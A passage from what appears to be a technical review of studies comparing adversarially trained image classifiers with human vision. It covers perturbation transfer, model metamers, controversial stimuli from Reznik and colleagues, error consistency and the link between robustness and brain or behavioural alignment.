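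Another result from the same study doesn't depend on that assumption. Perturbations made for one standard model often failed to affect another, even though both predicted the same brain areas equally well. The two models therefore give different predictions about which tiny change to a picture would most affect the brain, and at most one can be correct. Perturbations from adversarially trained models transferred better between models and made changes that people could interpret. This fits what Gaziv and colleagues found with human viewers, but it remains a prediction about brains until someone shows these images to people in a scanner.

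### What transfer shows

The experiments by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran and colleagues support the modest claim that people and standard networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns. The perturbations shift people's responses in the predicted direction, and flipped perturbations do so less. But the effect is so much weaker in people than in networks that it almost never determines what people call a clear photograph. The results are therefore compatible with the view that standard networks process images differently from people, as long as that view allows for a small effect on people.

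People's resistance to one network's perturbations doesn't show that they would resist those made with other networks, or every perturbation within a given distance. Whether people resist a perturbation depends heavily on the model used to make it. If Gaziv and colleagues had tested only the standard network, they would have been badly wrong to conclude that human categories are stable at an L2 length of 30. Every test of this kind gives a lower limit on how easily people's answers can change. Shorter perturbations that change their answers might be found with a better model of human vision, just as a better attack can lower a network's robust accuracy.

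Nobody has yet found perturbations that have a large effect on people within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. With the most efficient network that Gaziv and colleagues tried, perturbations needed an L2 length of about 9, one and a half times the maximum possible within that budget, before people chose the target 10% of the time. The best ImageNet network on RobustBench gets about 40% of images wrong within the budget, but those attacks use the network's own gradients. It is still unknown how people would do against attacks that used the gradients of human vision.

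## Whether robust models categorise images as people do

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks change people's answers far more than those made with standard networks, so robust networks must respond to some of the same patterns as people. They could still categorise images differently from people. The norm-bounded test covers only images very close to a photograph, whereas a category such as "dog" also includes drawings, photographs taken from unusual angles and badly distorted pictures.

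### Gradients that people can read

The gradient of the loss has one number for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture highlighting the pixels that most affect the loss. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues judged that these pictures match human perception much better when they come from adversarially trained networks. The team also used robust networks to gradually turn an image of one class into an image of another. The intermediate images were clean, like those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic pictures.

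Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes that people ignore too.

A linear classifier shows how this can make a gradient look cleaner. The gradient of its score is simply its list of weights. Suppose that a pixel's value, measured from the midpoint between two classes, averages $+\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other. A positive weight $w$ on that pixel adds $w\eta$ to the average margin by which the right class wins, and an L∞ attacker with budget ε can take away $w\varepsilon$. Under attack, the pixel therefore contributes

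$$w(\eta-\varepsilon).$$

With a budget of 0.1, a pixel with an η of 0.5 adds 0.4 per unit of weight, but one with an η of 0.02 subtracts 0.08. Adversarial training therefore favours the few pixels where two digits clearly differ and drops the many that differ only slightly. Tsipras and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where the standard linear classifier gave weight even to weakly informative pixels and the robust one did not. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by training an ordinary one on only the more informative pixels.

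A classifier's gradient can become easier to read just because the classifier has stopped using weak evidence. This brings the classifier closer to human vision, but it may still fail on a digit written in an unfamiliar style. The gradient also describes only how tiny changes to one image affect the classifier's output.

Images that a search builds from scratch are more informative because they can differ greatly from any photograph. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to make images from random noise, and people could usually pick out the intended category. However, when Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that networks confidently classify, the only recognisable ones came from the lowest-dimensional categories of the most robust networks.

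### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because they have the same effect on the eye's receptors. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network.

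An ImageNet classifier has metamers because it reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 scores. From almost any image, there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves every score practically unchanged. People discard a lot of information too, so a network's metamers are a fault only if people put them in a different category from the original photograph.

To make a metamer of a photograph $x$, the program starts with an image of random noise, $x'$, and follows the gradient to reduce

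$$\frac{\|a(x')-a(x)\|_2}{\|a(x)\|_2},$$

where $a$ is the list of activations at the chosen stage. Each later stage depends only on the one before it, so matching one stage also matches all the later ones, including the final answer. Earlier stages can still differ. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations were much closer to the photograph's than those of two random photographs are to each other, and if the network gave it the same label.

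Groups of about 20 people then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. They easily recognised metamers from the early stages of a network, which closely resemble the original photographs. Their accuracy fell at later stages, and for the last stages of all ten standard networks it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these last-stage images look like noise, but the networks classified them as successfully as the photographs. Networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern. Training image networks without labels didn't solve the problem, nor did training them to rely less on texture.

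In every image network the team tested, adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit doesn't come from noisy training images in general. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth helped less than adversarial training. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less often than photographs. The multiple-choice task probably made the metamers seem more recognisable than they were, since a vague outline can be enough to choose "bird" from 16 options.

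More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 image networks, but mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, although a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate relationship. Two modified versions of AlexNet were also about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other began with a stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often.

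This is possible because the two tests reverse the roles of people and the network. The robustness test checks whether the network keeps its answer for images that people can't distinguish from the photograph, whereas the metamer test checks whether people keep theirs for images that the network can't distinguish from it. A network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust on photographs of cats, but any image could be one of its metamers. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a network can also pass the metamer test without recognising anything, by merely copying its input.

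When people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from peculiarities of the individual network, not from features that networks share. People may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can make metamers for a person without access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues think human peculiarities are unlikely to explain the mismatch, because changes to training and design considerably reduced those of the networks. That reduction shows that a recognition system doesn't need so many peculiarities, but it doesn't show how many human perception has.

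### Controversial stimuli

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of which of two good models is more like people, because both usually give the right answer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) instead searched for "controversial stimuli", images that two models confidently classified differently, and asked people to classify them.

Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, summarise the results of that study, which used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a robust network disagreed with a standard one, people tended to agree with the robust one. This is good evidence that adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's. But when two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image, so their responses are weak evidence of where they would put the boundary between two real categories.

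For their own experiment, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator called BigGAN to keep the pictures recognisable. They chose two networks, $f$ and $g$, and two categories, $A$ and $B$, and searched for an image $x$ that minimises

$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x).$$

Here $f(A\mid x)$ is the first network's probability for $A$, and $g(B\mid x)$ is the second network's probability for $B$. If both probabilities are 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so the total is low only when both probabilities are high. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator and kept the variations with the lowest totals. It doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it.

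The team used four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, which form six pairs, and eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. They had three images for each pair of classifiers and each assignment of categories, or 1,008 in total. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classifiers' answers with no time limit, and ten people saw each image.

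| What predicted a participant's choice | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made using that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made using two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

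The four networks' scores in the first row average 50.0% because of how the test is designed. On each of these images, the two networks give opposite answers and the participant has to choose one of them. Exactly one network matches each response, so the pair always averages 50%. Two networks that agreed with people on 99.9% of all images would also average 50% on the images where they disagree with each other. The average is therefore not evidence that robust networks are no better than a coin toss at predicting people's choices.

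Reznik and colleagues also report scores near 50% on images where all ten participants agreed and on answers participants were certain about. They take this as a sign that the mismatch persists in clear cases, but the average is fixed at 50% in these cases too.

They reply that no particular network had to score 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. They are right, but the other three networks would have averaged about 38% in that simulation. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the others, but they don't show how close the four are to people as a group.

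A second measure avoids this problem by also taking account of confidence, since a network could be less confident when people disagree with it. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and the four networks scored between 0.02 and 0.15. But the search had chosen images that made both networks confident, so their confidence varied little.

The 17 other networks give stronger evidence because the team didn't use them to make or select the images, so all 17 could have agreed with people every time. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than participants matched one another (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). If a network's disagreements with people are unrelated to how divided people are about an image, a network with this score would give the majority's answer on about 73% of the images.

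Even this comparison puts networks at a disadvantage relative to people, because the team selected images on which robust networks disagree and nobody selected images on which people disagree. The 17 are also robust networks trained on the same kind of photographs. Suppose, for example, that 2% of all images are hard for robust networks, and that each network independently misclassifies 30% of those and classifies all other images correctly. Each network then agrees with people on 99.4% of all images. But any image on which two networks disagree must come from the hard 2%, and a third network would misclassify 30% of such images, so it would score only 70% in an experiment like this one.

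The 14-point difference is therefore good evidence that robust networks and people draw some category boundaries differently, but it doesn't show how often this matters for ordinary images. Selection also affects the comparison between networks. They agreed with one another on only 67.2% of the images, about as often as they agreed with people.

The experiment included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved these boundaries towards people's or away from them. The more robust of the 17 networks didn't agree with people significantly more often, although with so few networks the experiment could have detected only a strong correlation. Reznik and colleagues conclude that higher RobustBench scores alone shouldn't be expected to bring networks closer to people. This fits the metamer results. A simple explanation is that adversarial training specifies the right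 answer only near training photographs, and most of the generated images are probably far from any of them.

### Large changes that leave the answer unchanged

Borji also studied images far from the original photograph. A search alters each image until it is at least a set distance from the original, without changing the network's classification. In his pilot, five people tried to name the objects in altered CIFAR-10 images and were allowed to answer "cannot tell".

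| Minimum L2 change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| Network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage for people comes from only 12 to 40 answers, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single figure. Random noise of the same length made the images about as hard for people to recognise, so the unusual result is the network's full confidence in the right answer. On a ten-category sample of ImageNet photographs, a second network still gave the right label to only 10% of the images made with the first, so much of the effect is again specific to one network.

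The search worked just as well on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy, so Borji concludes that resistance to small changes and resistance to large ones are unrelated. He reports a correlation of −0.02 between them, but the search succeeded nearly every time on every network, so there was very little variation to correlate.

A bigger problem is that the search counts as successful whenever the network still gives the right answer after a large change, even if people would too. Brightening every value of a dark photograph by 0.29, for instance, is an L2 change of 16, but the object would still be easy to name. The result reveals a failure only if people can no longer recognise the picture. The pilot used images made with a standard network, so it doesn't show whether people would recognise those made with the adversarially trained network. The metamer results suggest that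 people might find those somewhat easier to recognise.

### Errors on ordinary and distorted images

Researchers can avoid selecting images against networks by showing people and networks the same photographs, some of them distorted, and comparing which ones each gets wrong. The usual measure is error consistency. If two observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

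$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two observers who are each right on 80% of images would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. If they actually agree in this way on 84%, κ is 0.5. Correcting for chance matters because very accurate observers agree on most images even when they find different ones difficult.

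According to *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), Geirhos and colleagues (2021) found that many strong networks match or exceed the accuracy of people who see each image only briefly, on most of the unusual image sets they tested. But as Bowers and colleagues pointed out, networks that are as accurate as people can still make different errors.

Generative classifiers, which model what the images in each category look like instead of only learning to tell categories apart, may categorise images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues cite work by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), who used text-to-image generators as classifiers and found that their errors corresponded strongly with people's error patterns. Golan's team had earlier found that generative classifiers predicted people's choices better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It is not yet known whether they would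 also do so on controversial ImageNet images.

Hoak and colleagues tested whether networks that resemble people more are also more robust. They took 118 networks from Brain-Score, averaged each network's scores separately for brain activity and behaviour, and attacked the networks with AutoAttack. The average brain score explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. The average behavioural score explained 7% at the smallest attack budget and was not significantly related to robust accuracy at the two larger budgets. Many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at those larger budgets.

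The largest L∞ budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet, because the team wanted a wide spread of scores. The results therefore mostly show which networks resist extremely small changes, and they may not hold for the highly robust networks on RobustBench.

Some benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Hoak and colleagues describe these as measures of a preference for texture, but several give a network a higher score for classifying by shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. A positive correlation between those scores and robustness means more robust networks rely more on shape, as people do. However, relying on shape isn't enough to make a network categorise images as people do. Feather and colleagues found that networks trained to depend less on texture still had metamers that people couldn't recognise.

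More training data doesn't close the gap between models and people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness rose only logarithmically with the amount of data, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. Even the best networks failed on images that people categorised easily.

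### Training on human judgements

If robust training makes networks more like people, training them to be more like people might also make them robust, though the evidence for this reverse effect is weaker.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues studied CLIP and DINO, two families of networks that turn images into general-purpose lists of features. They measured how well distances between these lists predict people's similarity judgements. One of their datasets, NIGHTS, records which of two pictures people think looks more like a third. Adversarial fine-tuning with an L∞ budget improved the predictions, although it usually makes a network less accurate at other tasks. This result concerns similarity rather than categorisation, and two networks can rank similarities equally well but place the boundary between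 "dog" and "wolf" differently.

For the opposite direction, Hoak and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2019), who trained networks to resemble recorded neural activity and found them more robust. They also cite Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), who found that networks better aligned with people did better on new kinds of photographs. That second finding is about natural images, and the earlier comparisons of ImageNet models showed that doing well on those is a poor guide to performance under attack.

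Claims that brain-like design makes networks robust also need to be tested with strong attacks. Dapello and colleagues (2020) reported that networks beginning with a simulated primary visual cortex were more robust. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven networks of this kind because AutoAttack couldn't run on them, which they attributed to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that the earlier results may have overestimated these networks' robustness, which is possible, but AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show that the networks are fragile.

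Fitting a network to human judgements may not be enough to make it robust, since attackers can fool LPIPS, a measure of image similarity fitted to such judgements. Researchers would probably also have to collect judgements of attacked images, or combine human judgements with adversarial training.
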